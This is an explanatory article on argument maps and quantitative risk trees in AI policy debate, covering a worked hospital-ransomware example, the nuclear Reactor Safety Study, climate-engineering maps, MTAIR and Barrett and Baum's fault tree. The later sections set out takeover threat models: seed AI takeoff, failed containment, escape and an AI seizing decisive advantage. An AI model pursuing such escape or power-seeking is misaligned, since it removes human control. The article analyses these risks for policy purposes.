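# Argument Maps and Quantitative Risk Trees in AI Policy Debate

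## What argument maps, fault trees and event trees are

An argument map is a diagram of the claims in a debate that shows which claims support or attack others. A risk tree is a diagram that breaks a harm into the steps that lead to it, usually with a probability for each step. Engineers have used risk trees since the 1960s, first for missiles and then for nuclear reactors. People who disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence have since adopted both tools.

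Argument maps, fault trees and event trees are meant to help people find the premise they disagree about. An official who works on AI policy may hear from one person that AI will soon help criminals cripple hospitals, and from another that this fear is overblown. Both may be well informed, but the official usually cannot tell which premise they disagree about: whether the models are good enough, whether criminals will use them, whether existing defences will hold, or how much damage would follow. The literature helps only partly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field that followed a workshop with 22 experts, notes that people contest both the steps of the catastrophic scenarios and the numbers in them, and that most work leaves this disagreement implicit in its narratives. Regulators want something firmer. The code of practice under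 the European Union's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models for "state of the art" risk modelling, but does not define it.

### One case in five diagrams

In this invented example, a criminal group wants to lock a hospital out of its patient records and demand a ransom. It uses an AI model to write emails that trick staff into giving up their passwords, and it also tries to get in through an old server that the hospital has neglected to update. Once inside, it targets the backups. The numbers below are also invented and refer to one campaign against one hospital.

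An **argument map** of this case might have at the top the proposal that the government should make developers test, before release, whether their models write such emails. Below it would be a supporting claim that AI-written emails will lead to more successful attacks on hospitals. One objection to that claim is that mail filters built on the same models will catch most of the emails. Another is that criminals already write good enough emails, and that the hard part comes after they get in. The map has no probabilities, but a reader and their opponent can each point to the box they reject.

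A **fault tree** starts from an unwanted event, the "top event", and works back through AND and OR gates to its possible causes. Here the top event is the hospital losing its records. Directly below it is an AND gate, because the attackers must get into the network and the backups must also fail. Below "the attackers get in" is an OR gate with two inputs, a password stolen by email and a break-in through the old server. Engineers search such a tree for its minimal cut sets, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines as the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. This tree has two: stolen password plus failed backups, and server break-in plus failed backups. Both include failed backups, which suggests spending money on the backups.

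The arithmetic follows the gates. For an OR gate whose inputs are independent, the rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

The last term is subtracted because simply adding the probabilities would double-count the cases in which both events happen. If the emails work with probability 0.2 and the server break-in with probability 0.1, the attackers get in with probability 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.28.

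An AND gate multiplies, but the second factor has to be a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The hospital's backups might fail with probability 0.05 on an ordinary day, but with probability 0.25 when intruders in the network are trying to delete them. The right product is then 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.07. An analyst who used the ordinary-day figure would get 0.014, a fifth of that, from a tree with the same structure.

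An **event tree** runs the other way. It starts from a first event, here the sending of the emails, and branches forward through what may follow, with a probability on each branch. Suppose the mail filter stops the emails with probability 0.6. If they get through, someone gives up a password with probability 0.5, and after that the backups fail with probability 0.25. The tree has four ends:

| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
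|---|---|---|
| The filter stops the emails | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| The emails get through, nobody gives up a password | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| The attackers get in, the backups hold | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 | 0.15 |
| The attackers get in, the backups fail | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.05 |

The four probabilities add up to 1, as they must. The last is 0.05, not the 0.07 from the fault tree, because the event tree starts from the emails and so has no branch for the server.

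A **Bayesian network** is a graph of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. It can include the attackers' skill, which both trees left out and which affects both whether their emails work and whether they find the backups. Suppose half of such groups are skilled. A skilled group gets a password with probability 0.3 and, once inside, destroys the backups with probability 0.3; for an unskilled group, both figures are 0.1. Averaged over both kinds of group, the probability of destroying the backups once inside is 0.2. Once somebody has given up a password, the odds are three to one that the group is skilled, so the estimate rises to 0.25. Jackson and colleagues count this kind of updating among the main advantages of Bayesian networks. However, every variable needs a table of probabilities, and they warn that it is hard to get well-calibrated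 numbers for those tables from experts.

An **influence diagram** adds two kinds of box to such a network, one for decisions and one for what the decision-maker values. In the hospital's diagram, a decision box, "buy offline backups", would have an arrow to "backups fail", and a value box would add the price of the backups to the cost of lost records. An analyst can then calculate which choice has the lower expected cost.

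### Where the numbers come from

AI has little history from which to estimate such probabilities. Touzet and colleagues describe two ways to cope. The first, expert elicitation, is a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from experts. Good practice includes training the experts to calibrate their estimates, choosing a varied panel, and following a fixed protocol such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds. The second, Monte Carlo simulation, accounts for the uncertainty that remains. Instead of a single value such as 0.25, the analyst enters a range of values for each uncertain input. The simulation draws a value at random for each input, computes the result, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results. This spread reflects only uncertainty about the inputs, so it does not account for a branch missing from the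 tree, such as one for the server.

Expected harm is the frequency of attempts times the probability that each succeeds times the damage per success. If criminals mount 40 such campaigns a year, each succeeds with probability 0.07 and each success costs $2 million, the expected harm is $5.6 million a year. Companies that quantify ordinary cyber risk already use the same three factors, which Jackson and colleagues list as threat event frequency, vulnerability and loss magnitude, and models that link AI capability tests to cyberattacks have a similar structure. This average doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. A $560 million disaster once a century also averages $5.6 million a year, but few governments would treat the two alike.

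### Three things a diagram can do

A diagram of this sort may serve a policy debate in three ways, and they need different amounts of evidence.

A tree may show where people disagree. For example, two officials might fill in the same tree and agree on everything except the backups, to which one assigns a probability of 0.25 and the other 0.02. Even if both numbers are wrong, the officials have found a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main dispute.

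A quantitative risk tree may estimate a risk so that someone can compare that risk with other dangers or with a legal limit. This comparison requires the numbers to be right, or at least an error range that reflects the real uncertainty.

A fault tree can also rank options. Suppose the hospital can afford to halve either the chance that the emails work or the chance that the backups fail. Halving the first lowers the total from 0.07 to 0.0475, while halving the second lowers it to 0.035, so improving the backups is the better option. This would hold for almost any other numbers in the tree, because halving an input to an AND gate halves the result, while halving one of two inputs to an OR gate always reduces it by less. A tree can therefore rank options correctly even when its figures are badly off, provided that the gates are right. A missing gate could reverse the order, for example if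 there were a third way for the records to disappear that bypassed the backups.

A risk model can do one of these jobs well and fail at another, as the American nuclear regulator learned publicly in the 1970s. It is therefore worth asking which job the users of any AI risk model want it to do.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the US missile programme, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), a history by the nuclear regulator's historian. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, lacked a credible probability for a worst-case reactor accident, which the trees might provide. A 1957 study had put the toll of such an accident at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Some experts the commission asked for a probability refused to give one because any number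 would lend credence to the idea that it could be known, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016).

Attempts in the 1960s somewhat supported them. General Electric estimated the odds of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Great Britain estimated the odds at between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Wellock reports that a senior adviser at the commission called the company's figure "nonsense".

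Under pressure from Congress and from opponents of nuclear power, the commission tried again in 1972, using fault trees and event trees on a much larger scale. It hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the work, which took some 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. By the time the results came out as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had taken over. The study's executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with other risks Americans faced. It put a person's chance of dying in a given year at one in 4,000 from motor vehicles and one in 5 billion from a reactor accident. It gave the uncertainty of the nuclear probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

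That was the second of the three uses, an estimate of absolute risk, and politicians treated it as one. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear policy, said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the study was helping to pass a law limiting companies' liability for accidents. He asked for an independent review, and the regulator appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis, including both earlier critics and defenders of the study.

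Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the trees a sound method, "just an implementation of logic", but criticized what went into them. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much. Data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the treatment of common-cause failures, like that of the hospital's backup, was inadequate. If each of two pumps fails one time in a hundred, and independently, both fail together one time in 10,000. If half of those failures come from the same botched maintenance of both pumps, they fail together about one time in 200.

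Lewis and colleagues also held that no tree can be mathematically complete. Analysts can only try to show that what they left out is small, and the reviewers were unconvinced that the study had done so for fires, earthquakes and human error. Some events also don't fit a yes-or-no branch. A valve may leak instead of sticking open or shut, and fires vary in size. The study's report was so hard to follow that outsiders could hardly check the calculations, and its executive summary, the part that policymakers read, understated both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty. Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had established.

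Their overall verdict closely matches the three uses. They wrote that the study had done best at giving people a logical framework for discussing reactor safety and at providing the relative probabilities of different accidents, but that it was only a beginning for absolute probabilities. They could cite a practical benefit of the relative figures, which had identified a check valve problem as the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one reactor type. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the reactors concerned.

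The regulator accepted the findings in January 1979, in a policy statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare designs or requirements, but never as the main basis for a decision. From then on, anyone who asked for the study would also get the review.

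Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant that its operators made worse. The study had named small coolant losses and human error as important contributors to risk at a time when most safety work concerned large pipe breaks. It had not predicted the actual sequence. Bartel notes that operators turned off pumps they needed. The accident supported the study's ranking of risks and the warning about completeness, but it was very little help in checking the absolute figure, since one event is almost no evidence about a rate.

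Both major inquiries into the accident recommended wider use of the method. By 1995, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had used it to write rules for plants that lose all alternating-current power and for reactors that fail to shut down, a failure for which expert estimates had once differed by a factor of billions. That year the agency's policy statement, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities*, called for more use of it, as far as methods and data allowed, to complement the older engineering rules. Data had improved a good deal by then. A study of five plants around 1990 drew on 15 more years of research and operation and, Bartel writes, got results similar to those of 1975, with the plants somewhat safer. Robert Budnitz, one of the 1978 reviewers, later judged the original frequencies "more or less right", though nobody could have known in 1978 whether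 they were. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short online history by Wellock for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also attributes the method's recovery to a change in purpose. Engineers no longer had to use it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies, and could use it to make them safer.

This reliance has since grown. In March 2026 the regulator published Part 53, a new, voluntary licensing route for reactors. Risk assessment is central to this route but largely complementary in the older ones, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements*, a plant on this route must have a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic risk evaluation or a combination of them, and update it at least every five years.

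It took about half a century, even with reactors of known design and a growing record of component failures. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor can fail, but nobody can yet do this for general-purpose AI systems. Unlike a pump that breaks by accident, the criminals in the hospital case would also deliberately target whichever branch the defenders had neglected. Analysts met the same difficulty when they applied event trees to terrorists.

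## Argument maps of the AI risk debate

The Reactor Safety Study drew criticism for its absolute numbers. An argument map usually has no numbers, so it avoids that problem, but officials also can't use it to learn how large a risk is. Its makers promise only that readers will be able to see the arguments in a dispute, how they bear on one another, and what anyone who takes a side must also accept. The best-documented attempt to do this for a government was about the climate, and it is a useful standard for judging the later maps of AI risk.

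### How Betz and Cacean mapped climate engineering

In 2010 Germany's research ministry commissioned six studies on different aspects of climate engineering, to be combined in a joint report. Climate engineering is large-scale technical intervention to offset global warming, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight or capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Gregor Betz, a philosopher of science at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and the research analyst Sebastian Cacean wrote the study on ethics.

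Betz and Cacean (2012) report in *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering* that they compiled an annotated bibliography, mapped the arguments they found in it, presented a draft at a symposium and a workshop in autumn 2010, and revised the maps in response to comments. Betz (2013) writes in *Mapping the climate engineering controversy* that the texts ranged from scientific articles and policy statements to media reports and popular science books.

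Most of the labour goes into reconstructing the arguments. People rarely state all their premises, so the analyst looks for the conclusion and the stated reasons, then adds whatever is missing until the conclusion follows. The central argument for research into climate engineering came out roughly like this, with T standing for any one technology:

1. T should be ready for use at some point in the future.
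2. Research that starts now will probably make it ready in time.
3. There is no better way to have it ready in time.
4. The side effects of the research are negligible compared with the benefit of having T ready.
5. If all this holds, the research ought to start now.

Therefore, research into T ought to start now.

Once the premises are explicit, they determine the arrows. One argument supports another if its conclusion is one of the other's premises, and attacks it if its conclusion denies one of them. Many critics fear that research would weaken efforts to cut emissions, which attacks premise 4. Others hold that using T would be morally wrong under any circumstances. This attacks premise 1, because there is no reason to prepare a technology that nobody may use.

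The map uses the letter T as a placeholder because climate engineering covers more than a dozen technologies, and a separate map for each would have repeated most of the same arguments. Readers have to substitute a particular technology for T before they can judge whether the premises are true. Even so, the map contains more than a hundred arguments. Betz and Cacean worked out only some of them premise by premise and sketched the rest in a few sentences. They also acknowledge that every reconstruction is an interpretation. As a safeguard, they followed the principle of charity and gave each argument the strongest form it allows.

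The last step is to test whether a position is coherent, which the study's closing chapter, *Coherent Positions and their Logico-argumentative Implications*, does for four invented positions. One favours developing a technology that brightens clouds over the ocean, on the ground that this is more efficient than cutting emissions. Anyone who holds this view accepts the central argument above and must reject the claim that emission cuts take priority, all five arguments for that claim, and every other argument that presupposes it. Another position favours machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to meet an ambitious climate target. Its supporters rely on the same central argument but can stay neutral on whether emission cuts come first. A minister who wants to fund research while still insisting on emission cuts can therefore hold the second position but not the first.

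The test is lenient, because a person can coherently reject an argument just by naming a premise they do not accept, without saying why. Somebody determined to keep a view can usually do so by denying enough premises, although the map shows which ones they have to deny.

An argument map does not establish which side is right, because it shows only that certain conclusions are true if certain premises are. A thesis supported by many arguments may still be false, and an argument under attack may survive because the attack depends on an absurd premise. Betz and Cacean considered it proper for scientific advisers not to take sides, since elected decision-makers should choose the goals in a democracy. Analysts can still look for claims that opponents share and proposals compatible with many different moral views.

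The map shaped the joint report, *Large-Scale Intentional Interventions Into The Climate System*, by Rickels, Klepper and colleagues (2011). Betz writes that the report opens with an overview map and a list of the pivotal arguments, and that the chapters on physics, society and governance state which of those arguments their findings bear on. A reader can thus trace a technical result back to the policy question it affects. Betz, who helped to develop the method, judged it "very helpful in compiling assessment reports", but added that its influence on policy depends on whether anyone reads the reports, and suggested talks, videos or an interactive website to reach more people. Betz does not name a decision that the ministry made differently because of the map.

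German researchers have since worked with participants in a policy debate to draw such a map. *Argumentkartierung von politischen Debatten* (Frank, Scheidler and Schmid, 2024) maps the dispute over whether Germany's future energy system should be decentralized, using three workshops, interviews and a survey with energy companies, trade associations, think tanks and civic groups. The researchers separated empirical arguments, which scientists could check, from arguments about goals, which the participants had to settle among themselves. This helps to identify apparent conflicts between goals that rest on a false empirical premise. Frank and colleagues also cite good evidence from schools and universities that argument mapping improves critical thinking, and infer that it probably improves policy discussions too. This is plausible, but officials who open a map once may benefit less than students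 who practise the skill for a term.

### From a diagram of cruxes to the MTAIR model

In 2019 the researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a one-page diagram of the main disputed hypotheses about whether advanced AI will be dangerous and how to make it safe. People who wrote about these dangers often had different reasons for concern, and their critics rejected different premises. The diagram linked hypotheses that depended on each other and included a short explanation of each hypothesis.

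Two years later a larger team began to publish an extension, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR). The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the project's first year, and the laboratory's staff worked with outside volunteers. The team planned first to draw a much fuller map from the literature and conversations with researchers, and then to turn it into a quantitative model with probabilities from experts.

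The map consists of modules, each containing a smaller diagram. One module covers analogies, such as what can be inferred from human evolution about how intelligence develops. Others cover progress in hardware, neuroscience and AI methods, and competition between developers. These feed into a module on the paths to high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly what people can do. From there the map leads to whether abilities would then grow gradually or in a sudden jump, and whether training might produce systems with goals that nobody intended. Further modules cover whether various research programmes would make such systems safe in advance, or at least let people correct them later.

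The map ends in two kinds of catastrophe. In one, a single AI system or a coalition of systems gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In the other, people gradually lose control without any such seizure of power.

In MTAIR, unlike in Betz and Cacean's map, an arrow runs from one hypothesis to another when information about the first would change the probability of the second. For example, people dispute whether advanced AI will pursue goals at all. The answer affects how likely such AI is to improve itself or design successors, which affects how sudden the growth in its abilities may be, which in turn affects the chance of catastrophe. The map has the structure of a Bayesian network without the probability tables. It clearly shows where a disagreement matters, but a reader who wants to know why someone expects AI to pursue goals has to look for the premises elsewhere.

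In the second stage, experts were to supply the missing probabilities, and a Monte Carlo simulation would then calculate the chance of each outcome. Users would be able to replace any expert's estimate with their own, or ask how the value of a safety programme would change if hardware improved faster than expected. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), presents an initial version of the software that can take probability estimates, but does not provide the outcome probabilities the team had set out to calculate.

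### A map of the "doom debate"

A newer project begins with the numbers. Herrington (2026), in *We made a map of the doom debate*, presents a website that a team of nine built at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try safety research. The team wanted a structure that everyone could accept, whatever they believed about AI. They concluded that only mathematical statements would qualify, and so built the site on one identity:

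P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not A) × P(E given not A).

E is the feared event, such as a catastrophe within 30 years, and A is the set of possible worlds in which AI makes that event more likely. The site divides A further by whether most of the danger comes from one AI system or several. It divides the single-system worlds by whether the system has an internal model of the danger it is causing, and then by whether the system expects that danger to come about. Users fill in their own probabilities.

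The site can then calculate which disagreement between two people matters most. In Herrington's example, A thinks that a world with several dangerous AI systems has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and B thinks 15%. If A adopted B's figure, A's total would move 2.2 percentage points towards B's. If B adopted A's, B's total would move 2.4 points. Each shift is the five-point gap multiplied by the probability that person gives to such a world, which must be 44% for A and 48% for B. Agreeing on one branch can also widen the gap between two people's totals, as when A is more pessimistic than B about everything else and B persuades A to be more pessimistic about this branch too.

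While dividing up the possible worlds for the tree, its makers noticed that they had been assuming any dangerous AI would intend to cause harm. They had hardly considered that a powerful and otherwise well-behaved system might cause harm by mistake, and afterwards they thought this much more likely.

Readers were less sure about the choice of branches. One did not see why it mattered whether the AI has a model of the catastrophe, and thought far more important questions were missing: how fast abilities will grow, whether current safety methods will keep working, and whether governments will take the danger seriously. Another reader's estimate depended mainly on whether countries would agree to a strong ban. Herrington's team replied that any shared structure will have parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others.

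That reply is a major concession, because the identity above holds for any way of dividing up the possible worlds, even by whether it rains in Paris on a given day. Everyone could therefore accept the tree even if it helped no one. A division helps only if people find the parts easier to judge than the whole, and these readers did not. The site's ready-made estimates for well-known people also need care, because an AI system inferred them from public statements and those people have not endorsed them.

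### Letting language models draw the map

All these teams read and sorted the arguments largely by hand. Meyer's (2025) thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, builds on MTAIR's approach but uses language models for this work. A model first converts a text into a hierarchy of claims in a simple notation for arguments, then adds probabilities to produce a Bayesian network. One test case was the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI systems may seek power. Meyer reports that the process took minutes, compared with weeks by hand, but calls the extraction imperfect and its validation preliminary. Carlsmith's text is also an unusually easy case, because he had already broken the argument into steps and assigned a probability to each.

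Ordinary talk is harder to map. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) extracted guests' statements about the effects of AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which interviews scientists, company founders and other public figures. Two language models independently reconstructed each guest's reasoning, and a third compared both versions with the source and settled on a final one. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They also filled in premises that the speaker had left out. About three quarters of the 1,943 conclusions depended on at least one of these unstated premises.

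The models then paired every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one and checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they identified the premises that clashed and set aside any clash that would disappear once another was resolved. The remaining clashes are the root disagreements. The table compares their types with the mix expected if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often it came up. It leaves out definitions, which made up only a few per cent.

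| Type of premise | Existential risk: expected | Existential risk: found | Jobs: expected | Jobs: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

On both topics, the guests disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. On a third topic, AI companions and human relationships, values and definitions seemed to matter more, but there were too few arguments to be confident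 of this. Nominal opponents on that topic often did not contradict each other. Only about a quarter of the pairs had incompatible conclusions, compared with 82% for existential risk.

This breakdown is more useful to a policymaker than a long list of arguments because it separates disputes about causes, which research can narrow, from disputes about values, which call for negotiation. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196. That is a good result for the extraction, but the percentages in the table also depend on a later step, in which the models judged which premises clashed and why. The percentages also describe only the guests of one podcast over eight years, and some of the arguments depend on when they were made. For example, one of the optimists' main arguments about existential risk was that no credible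 near-term path to superintelligence exists, a claim that may have meant something different in 2018 than in 2026.

Other designers want language models to help people build a map together. Bhatia, Parent and Bhatia (2026), in *Guided Sensemaking*, propose three AI agents. While a participant writes, one agent turns the draft into a small diagram of claims and evidence, and another asks about gaps in the reasoning. A third adds the finished contribution to a shared map and merges duplicates. The participants write all the arguments themselves. Bhatia and colleagues illustrate the design with an imagined class discussion of whether shared documents work better than taking turns to edit, and they hope it will later serve civic debates. They have not measured whether the design helps people learn or reason better, and leave that to future work.

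### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for its claims, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The maps described so far are for any interested reader, but a developer writes a safety case for the people who decide whether the system may go ahead, who may be the company's own managers or a regulator.

In the hospital example, the top claim might be that releasing the model will not make ransom attacks on hospitals appreciably more likely. The developer could argue that the model writes no better emails than criminals already have, citing test results, or that safeguards will stop criminals from using it, citing a report from people who tried to get round them. A reviewer attacks these premises as a critic would on an argument map. The reviewer might object that the testers gave up too early, or that the safeguards work only as long as nobody steals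 the model.

Safety cases differ from debate maps mainly in the burden of proof. Betz and Cacean's map leaves readers to weigh an unanswered objection, but in a safety case, an unanswered objection to a necessary premise is a reason not to release the model. A safety case also has a reader who must act on it by a certain date, which debate maps usually lack. However, its author wants a particular answer, which is a danger that a neutral map does not have. Someone mapping other people's arguments should read them charitably, but a reviewer of a safety case should look for the reading under which the argument fails.

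### What critics say, and the replies

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander explained why he always turns down argument-mapping projects that apply to him for grants. *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, calls such projects "well-intentioned, sophisticated, and doomed". Jamie Joyce, who runs the Society Library, a non-profit that maps public debates, replied with *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*. The reply, which was rewritten for fun in Alexander's style using the AI model Claude, makes the fullest case for large maps.

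Alexander's main objection is that real arguments do not fit the format. For example, even if COVID lockdowns hurt the economy, it does not follow that they were bad. Judging that would also require knowing the size of the economic damage, the other harms and the benefits, and having some view of how to trade them off. An opponent might still object to lockdowns on civil rights grounds, whatever the balance. Alexander argues that all of this is lost in a diagram of a few circles joined by arrows. Joyce answers that these further questions make up the map, and each gets its own box with its own evidence and objections. The Society Library's software has more than 20 kinds of link between boxes, including one for evidence that makes a claim less probable.

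Joyce is right that a map can include the further questions, but answering them is harder, as the climate map showed. Betz and Cacean found that the whole debate repeatedly depended on how to weigh side effects that are certain, probable or merely possible against each other, and that the participants never explicitly addressed this. The map was valuable for exposing this omission, but it could not determine how the side effects should be weighed.

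The same difficulty comes up with AI. Alexander recalls a panel on why people disagree about its risks. The closest it came to an answer was that some people give a lot of weight to a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, while others distrust such arguments and expect change to be slow, as it usually has been. Neither side has a fact wrong or commits a fallacy. The podcast study partly supports this, since disputes about current facts were much rarer than the number of factual claims would suggest. But such a study would classify the panel's disagreement as a clash of forecasts, without explaining why one side trusts theory more than the other. Joyce concedes that the real cruxes are usually about how to weigh different kinds of evidence.

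Size is a more practical problem. The Society Library's map of the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references. It took about 8,000 hours of research, or some four years of full-time work for one person. The software cannot display the whole map at once, and Joyce says it is still messy and unfinished because the grant ran out. Maps also go out of date. Betz and Cacean's map showed the debate as of spring 2011, and by the time their book appeared they had counted 44 new academic articles from that year alone. They called their analysis preliminary and asked for continuous updates.

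Joyce says the Society Library now uses language models to build maps ten times the size of the Diablo Canyon one, and if Meyer's figures hold up, keeping a map current may soon cost very little. Larger maps are no easier to read, but Joyce says hardly anyone needs to read them. A city council member who has to vote tomorrow gets a briefing or a decision model, and somebody can use the map to check it. This is a sensible use, but it differs from the one originally promised, because the council member has to trust whoever wrote the summary, as with any other briefing.

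Alexander and Joyce disagree about who wants such a map. Alexander thinks that almost nobody does, because people online want to score points or be told that they are right, and formal mapping is a slow way to get either. Joyce replies that the maps are for people who have to decide something or have yet to make up their minds, not for the people arguing, just as a trial record is not mainly for the two lawyers. Joyce lists a mediator who helps cities with ballot decisions, a senator and a think tank that asked which policy to pass, and OpenAI's policy team, which asked for maps. These requests show that some people in power are interested, but Joyce does not say what any of them did with the results. One day after Alexander's post, another inventor launched a debate-mapping site. Alexander, who had not tried it "because it won't work", linked to it by way of apology in Astral Codex Ten's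 *Open Thread 432*.

Harrison's *Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)* describes one or two months of work on a shared map of policy proposals, arguments, assumptions and open research questions. A researcher studying, say, American rules on making AI systems interpretable could have used it to look up what others already knew about competition with China. Harrison guessed that this might save more than half the time a literature review takes. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported MTAIR, rejected the grant application, and Harrison froze the project before it had any users. One commenter wrote that such tools had consumed "many years of brilliant lives - usually with marginal results".

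A rejected application is weak evidence that the idea was bad, and nobody got to test the estimate of time saved. More tellingly, Harrison thought that competing projects such as MTAIR focused heavily on collecting and modelling probabilities, and worried that this would make it hard to attract enough contributors and users. Yet probabilities are the most direct answer to Alexander's complaint that maps leave out weight. A map of several thousand claims would need several thousand probability estimates. One person can supply the estimates for an argument with half a dozen steps in an afternoon, but such a short argument leaves out most of what a full map contains.

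## Trees that break an AI catastrophe into steps

A fault tree from 2016 and a chain of premises from 2021 each reduce the argument about AI catastrophe to six conditions that must all hold. The fault tree has no probabilities. The 2021 chain assigns a probability to each premise and multiplies them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. That estimate became part of a long dispute over whether multiplying steps in this way makes almost anything look unlikely.

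### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum 2016) starts from a scenario that was common in writing on AI risk at the time. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. Its successors do the same, and this "takeoff" ends in a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to take over the world and uses it to cause the top event, a global catastrophe such as human extinction.

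Directly below it is an AND gate with two inputs, each of which depends on three further conditions. The superintelligence gains the power to take over if:

1. a takeoff to superintelligence is possible at all;
2. somebody builds a seed AI;
3. containment fails, so that nothing stops the takeoff or restrains its result.

It then acts unsafely if:

4. human attempts to give it safe goals fail;
5. it does not make its own goals safe;
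6. nothing deters it.

If any one of these conditions fails, the catastrophe does not happen by this route. Writers disagreed about several of them. Some expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to become cooperative by itself, which would make the fifth condition false. Others answered that almost any simple goal is dangerous. For example, an AI whose only goal is to play chess well might hoard the world's resources to play better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody could deter a system that already had such an advantage, which would make the sixth condition certain.

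The tree branches further below the second, third and fourth conditions. Somebody might build a seed AI by scanning a whole human brain, converting the scan into digital form and simulating it. Or they might use a new design, such as a system that is worse than humans at most things but exceptionally good at AI research. (The leading AI systems of 2026 are all new designs.) Below the fourth condition there are 30 boxes, because each of three approaches to making goals safe can fail in five ways, and each failure can happen before or during the takeoff.

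In some places Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to draw. Designers could build several safety measures into a seed AI, including safe goals, goals that stay the same as the system changes, and openness to correction by its trainers. If any one measure is enough to prevent catastrophe, all of them must fail for it to happen, which is an AND gate. If every measure is necessary, a single failure is enough to cause catastrophe, which is an OR gate. They drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?" and suggested assigning a probability to each version.

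Suppose there are four measures and each fails with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The AND gate gives 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, while the OR gate gives 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, which is 15 times as high. Uncertainty about which gate is right is structural uncertainty, or doubt about whether a model has the right steps and connections. Better estimates for the separate boxes would not remove it.

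Even careful writers can confuse AND and OR gates. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the takeoff fail *or* if restraints on the finished superintelligence fail, but they then explain this as a takeoff that happens *and* a superintelligence that nobody contains. Their definition of containment requires an AND gate, since success at either point would keep the AI from taking over.

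Decision boxes, borrowed from influence diagrams, show where somebody could intervene:

| Intervention | Where it enters the tree |
|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Every way of building a seed AI, and the building of a superintelligence without containment |
| Support for safety research | All 30 ways in which attempts at safe goals can fail |
| Enhancing human abilities, for example with brain-computer interfaces | Takeoffs slow enough for people to keep up |
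| Restrictions built into the AI | Escape from containment |
| AI systems that police other AI systems | Escape from containment |

Each arrow is separate because the same measure may work better in one place than in another. A review board might easily find a large dedicated project but miss a secret one, or one in another country. Barrett and Baum also warn that some measures could backfire. For example, enhanced humans might themselves build an unsafe AI.

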